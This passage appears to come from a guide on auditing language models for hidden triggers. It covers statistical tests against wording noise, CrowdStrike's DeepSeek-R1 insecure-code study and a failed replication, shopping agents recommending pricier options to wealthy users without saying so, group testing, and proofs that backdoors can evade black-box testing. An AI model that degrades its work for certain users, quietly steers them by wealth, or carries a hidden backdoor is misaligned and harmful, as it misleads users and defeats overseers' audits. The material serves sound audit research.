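Identical pairs measure how much responses to one prompt vary, but not how much responses change when the auditor rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Rewording can have a large effect in language models. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. Across 168,700 responses to each version of the prompt, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the name was written "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it was written "R.A. Fisher".

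A difference in responses caused by wording is a real difference between the two prompts, so sending more queries only makes it more statistically significant. An auditor who compares a candidate trigger with a neutral prompt could therefore find a "significant" effect for nearly any change in wording.

Acharyya and colleagues change the question that the test asks. An ordinary test asks whether the rate with the changed prompt, p′, equals the rate with the original. Theirs asks whether p′ lies within the range of rates that harmless rewordings produce. The auditor writes a set of rewordings, samples m of them, sends each one r times, and computes

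T = min_j |p̂_j − p̂′|

where p̂_j is the observed rate for rewording j and p̂′ is the observed rate for the changed prompt. The test reports an effect only if T exceeds a threshold, meaning that p̂′ is far from the rate for every sampled rewording. For the Fisher question, the rewordings added "Professor", varied the form of the name or replaced "was a" with "worked as a". The test then largely stopped flagging "R.A." but still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". With a large enough budget, it also detected "geneticist".

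The method needs very many queries. The smallest budget at which its formulas guaranteed a false-positive rate below 10% was 2 million responses. The whole experiment used about 20 million responses and cost around $200 on one rented processor. That is affordable for a small open model but not feasible through a commercial chat interface. The formulas are conservative, so a less formal test could use far fewer responses.

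A less demanding option is to rank the candidate trigger's effect against those of *placebo changes*, which alter the prompt in a similar way but should not matter. If the trigger were no different from 19 placebos, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of shifting the rate more than all of them. A good placebo resembles the trigger in length and kind. For "based in Tibet", "based in Nepal" is a better comparison than a prompt with no location.

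| Comparison | Example | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | "based in Nepal", sent twice | Run-to-run noise |
| Placebo pair | "based in Nepal" and "based in Bhutan" | Noise, or sensitivity to harmless wording |
| Trigger pair | "based in Nepal" and "based in Tibet" | Noise, sensitivity to wording, or the trigger |

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model writes less secure code when the system prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike is an American security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about insecure code.

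The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as cryptography and database access. The system prompt described a helpful coding assistant, and they added a context ("for a financial institution"), a geopolitical phrase ("run by the Falun Gong"), both or neither. None of these additions was relevant to the tasks. They sent each task five times in each of 121 configurations, including the one with no additions, for a total of 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 per model. They ran the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

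A language-model judge rated each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 randomly chosen responses that a person had also rated.

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. The company says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made code significantly less secure.

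R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. Because no outside filter was present, CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain names with negative characteristics. Worse code would then be a side effect, a case of emergent misalignment. An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* makes this somewhat more plausible. When researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless examples, it appeared aligned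 in standard tests but misbehaved when the system prompt mentioned coding. Because the researchers chose that training data, the experiment only shows that a DeepSeek model can learn such an association.

Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". The company gave a vulnerability rate for one very specific scenario, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other contexts, and Uren assumed that those rates were lower. A Republican congressman had already cited CrowdStrike's finding as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security.

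### How strong the Tibet result is

CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but gives neither p-values nor the test it used. The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose there are n responses in each group, with observed rates p̂₁ and p̂₂ and average rate p̄. The usual two-proportion test computes

z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

With rates of 19% and 27.2% and n = 250, z is 0.082/0.0377, or about 2.18. The two-sided p-value is about 0.03, which would be significant at the 5% level if Tibet had been the only comparison.

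But there were 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them had an effect, we would expect about six to pass a 5% test by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The Tibet result does not come close to meeting this stricter threshold.

The test was also too small to settle the question. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. The number of responses needed in each group is approximately

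n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, and z_α is 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level or 3.53 after correction for 120 tests. Detecting a difference as large as the Tibet result therefore takes about 410 responses per group without the correction and about 1,000 with it. CrowdStrike had 250, which gave a power of about 59% without the correction and 9% with it.

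Even these figures overstate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware, summarizing an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group or region named. Compared with that closer baseline, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points.

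| Rates compared | p-value with 250 responses per group | Needed per group, one test | Needed per group, 120 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% (no additions; industrial control system in Tibet) | 0.03 | 410 | 1,000 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% (industrial control system; the same in Tibet) | 0.26 | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| 87.0% and 94.8% ("RA Fisher"; "R.A. Fisher") | 0.002 | 210 | 510 |

By this standard, the two periods in a statistician's initials had a larger effect than the mention of Tibet. This comparison shows why the test needed placebos, but it doesn't show that wording explains the Tibet result, because the Fisher question used a different, much smaller model. CrowdStrike's list already contained some reasonable placebos, such as "based in the USA" and the names of ordinary companies. If CrowdStrike published the rates for all 121 configurations, readers could see whether Tibet stands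 out.

The Post also reported that code for the Islamic State had flaws 42.1% of the time, a much larger effect that would pass the Bonferroni correction if it rests on 250 responses. However, R1 refused 61% of those requests, so there may have been far fewer programs to rate. Developers in any country might also train a model to avoid helping the Islamic State. R1 may therefore write worse code for groups it has learned to treat as bad, whether or not they are sensitive in China.

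Pooling the contexts in the same data could give a clearer answer. The 121 configurations fit a design in which 13 named organizations appeared alone, and each of the other 12 contexts (counting "none") appeared with each of nine geopolitical phrases (also counting "none"). If that was the design, CrowdStrike has 3,000 responses for each phrase. Comparing the other eight phrases with "none" would have 80% power, after correction, to detect a rise of about four points. But pooling can hide an effect limited to one context, as averaging over personas can in the X audit. If Tibet added 8.2 points for industrial control systems and nothing elsewhere, the average rise would be only 0.7 points.

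The other option is to match by task. Both groups contain the same 50 tasks, and some are surely harder to do securely than others. The calculation above treats that variation as noise. If the auditor instead subtracts one group's rate from the other's within each task and averages the 50 differences, the variation between tasks cancels out. If half of the total variation is between tasks, the required sample falls by half and the Tibet p-value drops to about 0.002, which still doesn't pass the correction.

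If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, the measured difference shrinks, and the true effect would be larger than reported. But code written for an organization in Tibet may mention Tibet, which might change how the judge rates it. A person checked only 85 responses, fewer than one per configuration, which is too few to rule this out. Removing the trigger words before judging would help.

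### Attempts to reproduce it

At least one small team has tried to reproduce the coding result and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted by a researcher under the name gersonkroiz, describes testing two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each. The judge's ratings showed no noticeable difference. The team then used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that detects vulnerabilities with code-analysis software instead of a language model, and again found no noticeable difference. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, though on one set it began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

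These results weaken CrowdStrike's claim but don't refute it. If the effect is as large as CrowdStrike reported, a test with 100 responses in each group would detect it only about 28% of the time. With 282 in each group, the chance rises to 64%, but it is only 23% if Tibet's own contribution is 4.4 points. In the first test, the judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The team lacked a security background and many details of the original method, and warned that the failure might be due to its own approach.

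The evidence that R1 treats Chinese politics differently is better for direct questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to R1 and several other models. R1's answers deviated more from those of the baseline models in all ten categories. R1 did not stand out on 100 sensitive questions about American politics, included for comparison. But a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out even on the Chinese questions. An auditor therefore needs to record both the model's name and which copy of it produced the responses.

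### Shopping agents and wealthy users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, used a stronger design to test whether AI agents with access to personal data recommend more expensive products to wealthy users.

The study used 32 fictional users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, life events and neighborhood. Each wealthy user had a counterpart who differed only in finances, which gave 16 matched pairs. The users made the same requests for flights, health insurance or PhD programs. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200, so any difference in average price came from the agent's choices rather than from sellers changing their prices.

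For the main test, the researchers subtracted the poorer user's average price from the wealthier user's in each of the 16 pairs. If finances had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A sign-flip test, which is a permutation test for matched pairs, counts how many of the 65,536 possible combinations of signs produce an average at least as extreme as the real one. Because they tested many models and products, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings and is less strict than Bonferroni.

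Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for every type of product with enough valid data. The extra amounts for flights depended on what the agent could see:

| Model | Full profile | Full inbox, no profile | Profile without finances | Email subject lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +$198 | +$59 | +$4 | −$2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +$177 | +$91 | +$17 | −$1 |
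| GPT-5 | +$107 | +$23 | −$11 | +$1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +$92 | +$41 | −$1 | $0 |
| GPT-5-nano | +$13 | +$5 | −$2 | −$1 |

The last column is an identical-pair test. All users' inboxes had the same subject lines, and the agent could not open any emails, so it had no way to tell the users apart. Across all 13 models, the flight differences in this condition ranged from −$11 to +$6, which gives an estimate of the noise floor. Most of the full-profile differences are far above it. The range was wider for insurance, from −$39 to +$22 a month.

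Withholding one attribute at a time showed which ones mattered. Withholding finances nearly eliminated the difference, while withholding employment left it in place or increased it. For GPT-5.5, withholding employment raised the insurance difference from $122 to $171 a month. Each comparison used 320 requests per group, not many more than CrowdStrike's 250. The results are clearer than CrowdStrike's mainly because the effects are larger and the comparison is better matched.

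A wealthy user may prefer to pay more for a more comfortable seat, so a higher price is stronger evidence of harm when the user asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the differences were only $21 and $20. The responses rarely mentioned that anything other than price had been weighed, so a user who saw only one set of recommendations would have had no reason to suspect that wealth had affected them. Setting a numerical price limit reduced the difference more than asking for the cheapest option did, and brought it close to zero for most of the capable models.

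*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested how often the older gpt-3.5-turbo recommended a sponsored, more expensive flight, with 100 trials for each combination of user wealth and site commission. The rate rose by 78 to 80 percentage points when the user's wealth increased from $500 to $200,000, but changed by at most 7 points when the commission increased from 1% to 20%.

The fictional users in the preprint represent extremes. One email in a wealthy user's inbox reports capital gains of $847,000, while the matching email for a poorer user reports wages of $31,400. Starting with a strong contrast is sensible because it gives a trigger the best chance of showing an effect, but it leaves open how agents treat people in between. The researchers tested the commercial models through their APIs. OpenAI responded that the version the researchers had tested differs from its consumer shopping product,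 according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). An auditor could check this by running the same matched pairs in the consumer product.

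## How many queries it takes to find an unknown trigger

A paired comparison needs a candidate trigger. An auditor without one can send a model many different queries and have a judge look for responses that show the behavior. The chance that a single query reveals it is

p = f × a × s

Here f is the share of the auditor's queries that contain the trigger, a is the activation rate, and s is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it detects. The rates multiply because a query succeeds only if it contains the trigger, the model then shows the behavior, and the judge detects it.

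### The rule of three

If the queries are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to equal 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a more general form, ln(1/η)/ε queries, where ε is how often the trigger appears and η is the chance of missing it that the auditor is willing to accept. For a 99% chance of a hit, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6. Srivastava's formula assumes that every query with the trigger reveals the behavior. If some don't, p replaces ε.

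Suppose that the trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 queries, the activation rate is 70%, and the judge recognizes 90% of real cases. Then p is 0.0001 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.000063, and the auditor needs about 47,600 queries. With the same judge, other triggers would take:

| How often the trigger appears | Queries needed at 70% activation | Queries needed at 10% activation |
|---|---|---|
| In every query | 4 | 32 |
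| 1 in 100 | 480 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47,600 | 333,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.8 million | 33 million |

In the first row, the auditor has guessed the trigger. A correct guess reduces the number of queries needed from 47,600 to 4, so a good list of candidate triggers helps much more than running more queries.

An auditor with no guess about the trigger should send many different prompts once each instead of repeating a few. If the auditor in the example sent each prompt ten times, the same budget would cover only 4,760 different prompts. The chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 38%, and repeating them would not raise it.

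By the same rule, if n queries reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 queries. A harmful trigger could still be rarer than that, and the bound applies only to the kind of queries the auditor sent. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and then sold to someone who always drives in snow.

Srivastava also proves how inaccurate a risk estimate can be in this situation. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 test queries but in half of real conversations, and the model is either always harmful when the trigger appears or never harmful. However the auditor uses 1,000 random test queries to estimate the rate of harm in real conversations, the estimate will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average in one of the two cases.

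### False alarms

The 47,600 queries in the example produce three true hits on average. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary responses, there are also about 48 false alarms, so only 3 of the 51 flagged responses, or 6%, are real. Real judges may do much worse, and all the errors that Lamerton and Roger found in their judge were false positives. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary responses would produce about 4,760 false alarms.

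Sending more queries does not reduce the number of false alarms per true hit, which is roughly the judge's false-positive rate divided by p, the fraction of queries that contain the trigger. The auditor can lower this ratio by choosing queries that are more likely to contain the trigger. If the auditor can focus on a topic where the trigger appears in 1 of 100 queries, getting three true hits takes about 480 queries and produces half a false alarm on average.

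The auditor can also recheck all 51 flagged prompts by sending each one ten more times, which takes 510 queries, about 1% of the original search. The judge should flag about six of the ten new responses to a prompt that contains the trigger, while a prompt flagged by chance will almost never be flagged again. This works only if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of answer will flag it every time, so a person should read the responses that are flagged again.

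### Testing many candidates at once

A confirmed hit shows that something in the prompt is a trigger, but not which part. An auditor with a long list of candidate triggers similarly needs to find which of them, if any, is real. *Group testing* puts many candidates into one query and splits them up only if the group shows the behavior. Laboratories save tests the same way by pooling blood samples.

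Suppose that exactly one word in a list of 1,024 is active:

1. The auditor puts 512 of the words into one prompt and sends it four times.
2. If any response shows the behavior, the active word is among those 512. If none does, it is probably in the other half.
3. The auditor splits the remaining words in half and repeats.

Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds leave one word, for a total of 40 queries. Testing each word separately four times could take 4,096.

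Four tries per group are enough only if the activation rate is high. In the example, a query containing the trigger reveals the behavior 63% of the time, so the chance that all four tries miss is 0.37⁴, or about 2%. A ten-round search finds the right word about 91% of the time. If the activation rate were 10%, the auditor would need about 42 tries per group for the same reliability, or 420 queries in total.

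Halving also ends on a single word even if no word in the list triggers the behavior, because when one half doesn't trigger it, the auditor assumes the other half does. The auditor should therefore test the whole list first and test the final word again at the end.

### XRay and Sunlight

Each round of halving depends on the result of the previous one. This is slow on an advertising platform, where a targeted ad may take days to appear, so platform auditors have set up all the tests in advance instead. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) used this approach to work out which emails in a Gmail account had attracted which ads. The tool copies a random selection of the emails into each of several extra accounts and records the ads that each account receives. If nearly all the accounts that saw an ad contain the same email, that email probably attracted it.

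Lécuyer and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of accounts needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of emails. If each account contains a random half of the emails, an unrelated email has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all of ten accounts that saw the ad. Each further account that sees the ad halves this chance, so doubling the number of emails requires only about one more such account.

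XRay's experiments fit this. For 20 emails, 16 accounts were enough to find more than 85% of the targeted ads, and using 100 accounts improved that by only 1.9%. Going from 2 emails to 51 raised the number of accounts needed from 8 to 21. Amazon and YouTube tell users why they see a recommendation, so XRay's results could be checked against those explanations. With 20 products or videos, it found over 90% of the true links between those items and the recommendations, using 8 accounts on Amazon and 12 on YouTube.

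XRay assumes that an ad responds to one email or a small combination, and that it appears at a fixed rate in accounts with the right email and at a lower rate in others. It also assumes that accounts are independent and that the service doesn't try to disrupt the audit. Some of these assumptions are shaky. For instance, an advertiser's daily budget can run out mid-experiment. Similar inputs cause more trouble. When an Amazon wish list contained several products from the same category, the share of true links that XRay found fell from 97% to 30%, because accounts could receive the same recommendation for different products. Placing similar products in the same accounts raised the share to 93%.

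XRay gave auditors no measure of how confident to be in any single finding. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) solved this by splitting the accounts at random into two sets. It uses the first set to form hypotheses, such as "this ad goes to accounts that contain email A or email B", and tests each hypothesis on the second. It then corrects the p-values for the number of hypotheses.

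The Gmail experiment used 119 accounts and more than 300 emails, and each account had a 20% chance of receiving each email. If five accounts in the second set saw an ad and all five contained the suspected email, the chance of a coincidence is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Over 33 days in 2014, Sunlight classified 2,890 of 19,543 ads as targeted. It linked some of them to emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money problems, although Google stated on a help page that it did not target ads on such information. In a second experiment with 200 browsing profiles, Sunlight classified 931 of 19,807 web ads as targeted.

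The extra rigor made Sunlight miss more true links. On the Amazon and YouTube data, every link it reported was correct, compared with 81% and 93% for XRay, but it found only about half of the true links. Lecuyer and colleagues also found that the method that proposed the most hypotheses did not have the most left after correction for multiple testing, because its many weak guesses made the correction stricter for the good ones. This gives auditors of language models a reason to drop implausible candidates before testing.

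Both designs transfer fairly directly to language models, with prompts in place of accounts. To find one active word among 1,024, an auditor could send prompts that each contain a random half of the list. After 20 prompts have shown the behavior, there is about a 0.1% chance that any unrelated word was in all of them. At the rates in the running example, getting those 20 takes about 64 prompts, compared with 40 queries for the halving method, but the auditor can send all 64 at the same time.

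### Where group testing fails

Halving fails when a trigger needs two conditions at once, such as two words in the same prompt. The two words have about a 50% chance of landing in different halves in the first round. Neither half then shows the behavior, and the auditor may continue with a half that contains only one of the words. If they land in the same half, a later round will still separate them. An auditor who suspects this can keep one half of the list in every prompt while halving the other, then swap the two halves and repeat.

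Random selections work better for triggers that require several words, but they need more queries as the number of words rises. A random half of the list contains both words of a pair a quarter of the time and all three words of a triple an eighth of the time. In XRay's proof, the number of accounts grows with r × 2ʳ, where r is the number of conditions, so a trigger with three conditions could need 12 times as many accounts as a trigger with one. Sunlight detects an ad that responds to email A or email B, but not one that requires both. This is a serious limitation for language models, since Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty models had triggers that required more than one condition.

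Some conditions also can't go in the same prompt. A user can't be both 20 and 70 years old, and a prompt that lists many home countries doesn't describe a user from any one of them. The auditor can give each simulated user only one value for each attribute like these, but can still vary several attributes at random across users.

Testing many candidates in one prompt may also dilute the trigger. A model may respond to "based in Tibet" in an otherwise ordinary request, but not when Tibet is one of 512 places in a list. If dilution reduced the activation rate from 70% to 7%, four tries would miss an active group 75% of the time. The auditor can check for dilution with a known behavior, such as DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong. The test is to add Falun Gong to a list of 511 organizations that don't trigger refusals and see whether the model still refuses.

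Smaller groups reduce the risk and still save most of the queries. With 64 groups of 16 words, the auditor needs 256 queries to find the active group and 16 more to find the word within it. The total of 272 is about 7% of the number needed to test each word separately.

Group testing reduces the number of queries needed per candidate, but it can only find a trigger that someone has thought to put on the list. In principle, repeatedly halving a list of all 3 × 10²³ possible five-token passphrases would find the right one in about 78 rounds, but the first prompt would have to contain half of them.

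### Letting an AI look for patterns

An auditor can also have a language model propose hypotheses, test them and report what it finds. Such an agent can try many more ideas than a person, but it may mistake a few odd responses for a pattern. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often this happens.

They used the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the running example, reporting all 51 flagged prompts would produce 48 false findings, or 94% of the total. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction in the shopping-agent study limits this rate.

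The researchers tested five existing approaches, none of which included a statistical test. The approaches ranged from asking the target model about itself to using an agent that keeps a research log. The tasks involved ordinary behaviors, such as which recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, or when an image generator favors cats of a certain color. No list of true behaviors existed, so the researchers tried to reproduce each finding with 100 new queries and estimated the false discovery rate from the results, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

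The standard guard is a procedure called eBH. In their version, half of the query budget goes to finding hypotheses and the other half to testing them on new responses. The procedure converts the result of each test into an *e-value*, which works like the winnings from a $1 bet against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the average payout is at most $1, so a large payout is evidence against it. An auditor who tests up to K hypotheses and accepts a false discovery rate of α can report the k strongest if each has an e-value of at least

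K / (α × k)

With 100 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten findings need only 100 each. Unlike some other corrections, this one stays valid when hypotheses overlap, as they often do when an AI proposes variations on one idea.

The guard brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. One reason for this reduction is that the auditor has to choose K in advance. If an auditor allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 20, the threshold is five times as high as it needs to be.

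The paper's own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. This would normally bias the results, because an agent could decide how many to test after seeing the results. In its basic form, DISCO therefore shows the agent only a rough range for each e-value and none of the target's responses. The agent must also stop testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once the evidence is very strong. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

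DISCO assumes that the model's answer depends only on the current query, so it does not suit a chatbot with memory. It also doesn't make rare behaviors much easier to find. If a trigger worked only 1% of the time, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 new queries containing it would produce the behavior, and a real trigger could be dismissed as false. DISCO is more useful for deciding which of the many hypotheses an AI generates deserve further work.

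### Estimating rare behavior from near-misses

Measuring how often a rare behavior occurs takes many random queries. If each query has probability p of a hit, an estimate with a relative error of about 10% takes roughly 100 hits, or 100/p queries, compared with 3/p for a good chance of at least one hit. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reduce the number of queries with a method called RareTrap, which works through a series of less extreme events. They note that OpenAI's simulation of deployment conditions also loses precision when events are rare enough.

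RareTrap needs a score that shows how severe each response is. One of the behaviors they studied was running on far too long, with the number of tokens as the score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated how often a response would reach 6,000 tokens:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. They made small changes to the prompts behind those responses and kept only changes that stayed above 492 tokens. The longest 10% of this new set reached 1,022 tokens.
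3. They repeated the process, and the threshold rose to 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last set, about 23% of responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries. That many random prompts would have produced less than one hit on average. In four cases where random sampling was feasible as a check, the two methods' average estimates agreed.

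The probability applies only to the prompts that the method draws from, which are 40-token strings chosen using the vocabulary of another, usually smaller, model. These strings don't represent what people ask. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. RareTrap can therefore compare models on the same set of prompts, but it can't estimate how often users will encounter a behavior.

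More importantly for hidden triggers, the score has to rise as the prompts get closer to the trigger. A search for long responses can use one long response to find a longer one. But with an all-or-nothing passphrase, a prompt with four of the five tokens right gets the same ordinary response as a prompt with none. All 1,000 initial responses would have the same score, so there would be no best 10% to build on. If each correct token changed the response, an auditor could find the tokens one at a time in at most 250,000 guesses, instead of searching every combination.

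Srivastava proves a general version of this limit. In the proof, the trigger consists of inputs scattered so that each new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the earlier responses were. The chance of a hit in m queries is at most m × ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, no auditor has more than a 10% chance of success with 1,000 queries. This is a worst case. When the trigger is a topic or a type of user, its inputs are related, so an auditor can guess them, and group testing uses this.

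### Triggers hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can hide a trigger from any feasible amount of testing. The result concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. Without the key, a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

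The theorem holds for every training procedure and has two main assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The second is that the tester has limited computing power. A tester with unlimited time could find the trigger by trying every input, but the theorem rules out any method whose running time stays practical as the key gets longer.

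An example of the trigger in use would prove that the backdoor exists but would not help the tester produce another, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. An auditor who can only send queries therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor, however many clean responses they collect. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the model itself.

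Not every method of planting a backdoor can achieve this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add training examples, labeled according to whether they contain the trigger. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples could learn it in the same way. An attacker therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

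Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor still looking for a first example through a chat window does not have.

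## Audits through real users' accounts and donated data

Simulated users, paired profiles and group testing all start from something the auditor thought of. Real users bring their own names, histories and problems to a chatbot, in combinations that no auditor would invent, and some of them may already have set off a hidden behavior. Researchers collect evidence from real users in three main ways:

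- A browser extension or desktop app records what the system shows the user.
- A browser extension sends the researchers' questions through the user's own account and records the answers.
- The user downloads their history, often under a law that gives people a right to their own data, and donates the file.

Recordings and downloads contain whatever the users happened to do, so they can include triggers the auditor hasn't thought of, but they are hard to compare because users did different things. When the auditor sends the questions, the answers are easy to compare, but a hidden behavior will appear only if one of the questions triggers it.

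### Recording what users see

RegretsReporter was a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes the results from July 2020 to May 2021. The extension had 37,380 users in 190 countries, of whom 1,662 filed 3,362 reports. Each report identified the video and how the user had reached it. If the user agreed, it also listed up to five YouTube pages loaded beforehand. The extension counted how many videos each volunteer watched, because one regretted video out of 5 is a much higher rate than one out of 100.

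Videos that YouTube had recommended made up 71% of the reports. This is weak evidence against the recommender, because a YouTube executive had said that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time. A more informative finding is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people choose what they search for, so they would probably regret those videos less often even if the recommender were harmless. Mozilla acknowledges that the data can establish what happened but not why YouTube recommended a given video to a given person.

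A report button also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and the wealthy users in the shopping-agent experiment probably would not have noticed.

Citizen Browser, built by the news organization The Markup, collected data automatically instead of relying on users' judgment. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes a desktop app that opened Facebook in each panelist's signed-in browser one to three times a day and recorded public posts, advertisements and suggested groups. Such tools can work without the platform's permission, though Facebook demanded in 2020 that New York University end a similar project, the Ad Observatory.

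The panel began with more than 1,000 paid participants. According to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021), 2,601 people had contributed data by March 2021. The Markup used the data to compare what Facebook showed to women and men, to Biden and Trump voters, and to millennials and baby boomers.

Panels like this are good at showing that something happens. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* notes that Citizen Browser found Facebook still recommending political groups well after promising to stop. This finding needed no comparison group, since any such recommendation broke the promise. Panels are less suited to explaining why one group of users sees more of something than another. The Markup warned readers not to treat such differences as proof that Facebook had targeted anyone, because a user's friends and groups also affect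 the feed.

The comparisons also left out rare content. An item counted only if it reached at least seven panelists or 1% of the people in the comparison, whichever was larger. The rule prevents readers from drawing broad conclusions from a few feeds, but it would usually remove a behavior that affects 1 user in 1,000. An auditor looking for hidden triggers would need to keep the rare items and examine them separately.

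### An experiment on volunteers' accounts

Mozilla's next study used random assignment to test whether YouTube's controls worked for real users. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomly set each volunteer's button to send a "Dislike", remove the video from the watch history, send "Not interested", send "Don't recommend channel" or do nothing. Another group had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part and received about 568 million recommendations. Of the participants, 6,147 rejected at least one video.

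The volunteers whose button did nothing were the control group, used to measure how often YouTube recommends videos similar to a rejected one when it receives no signal. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

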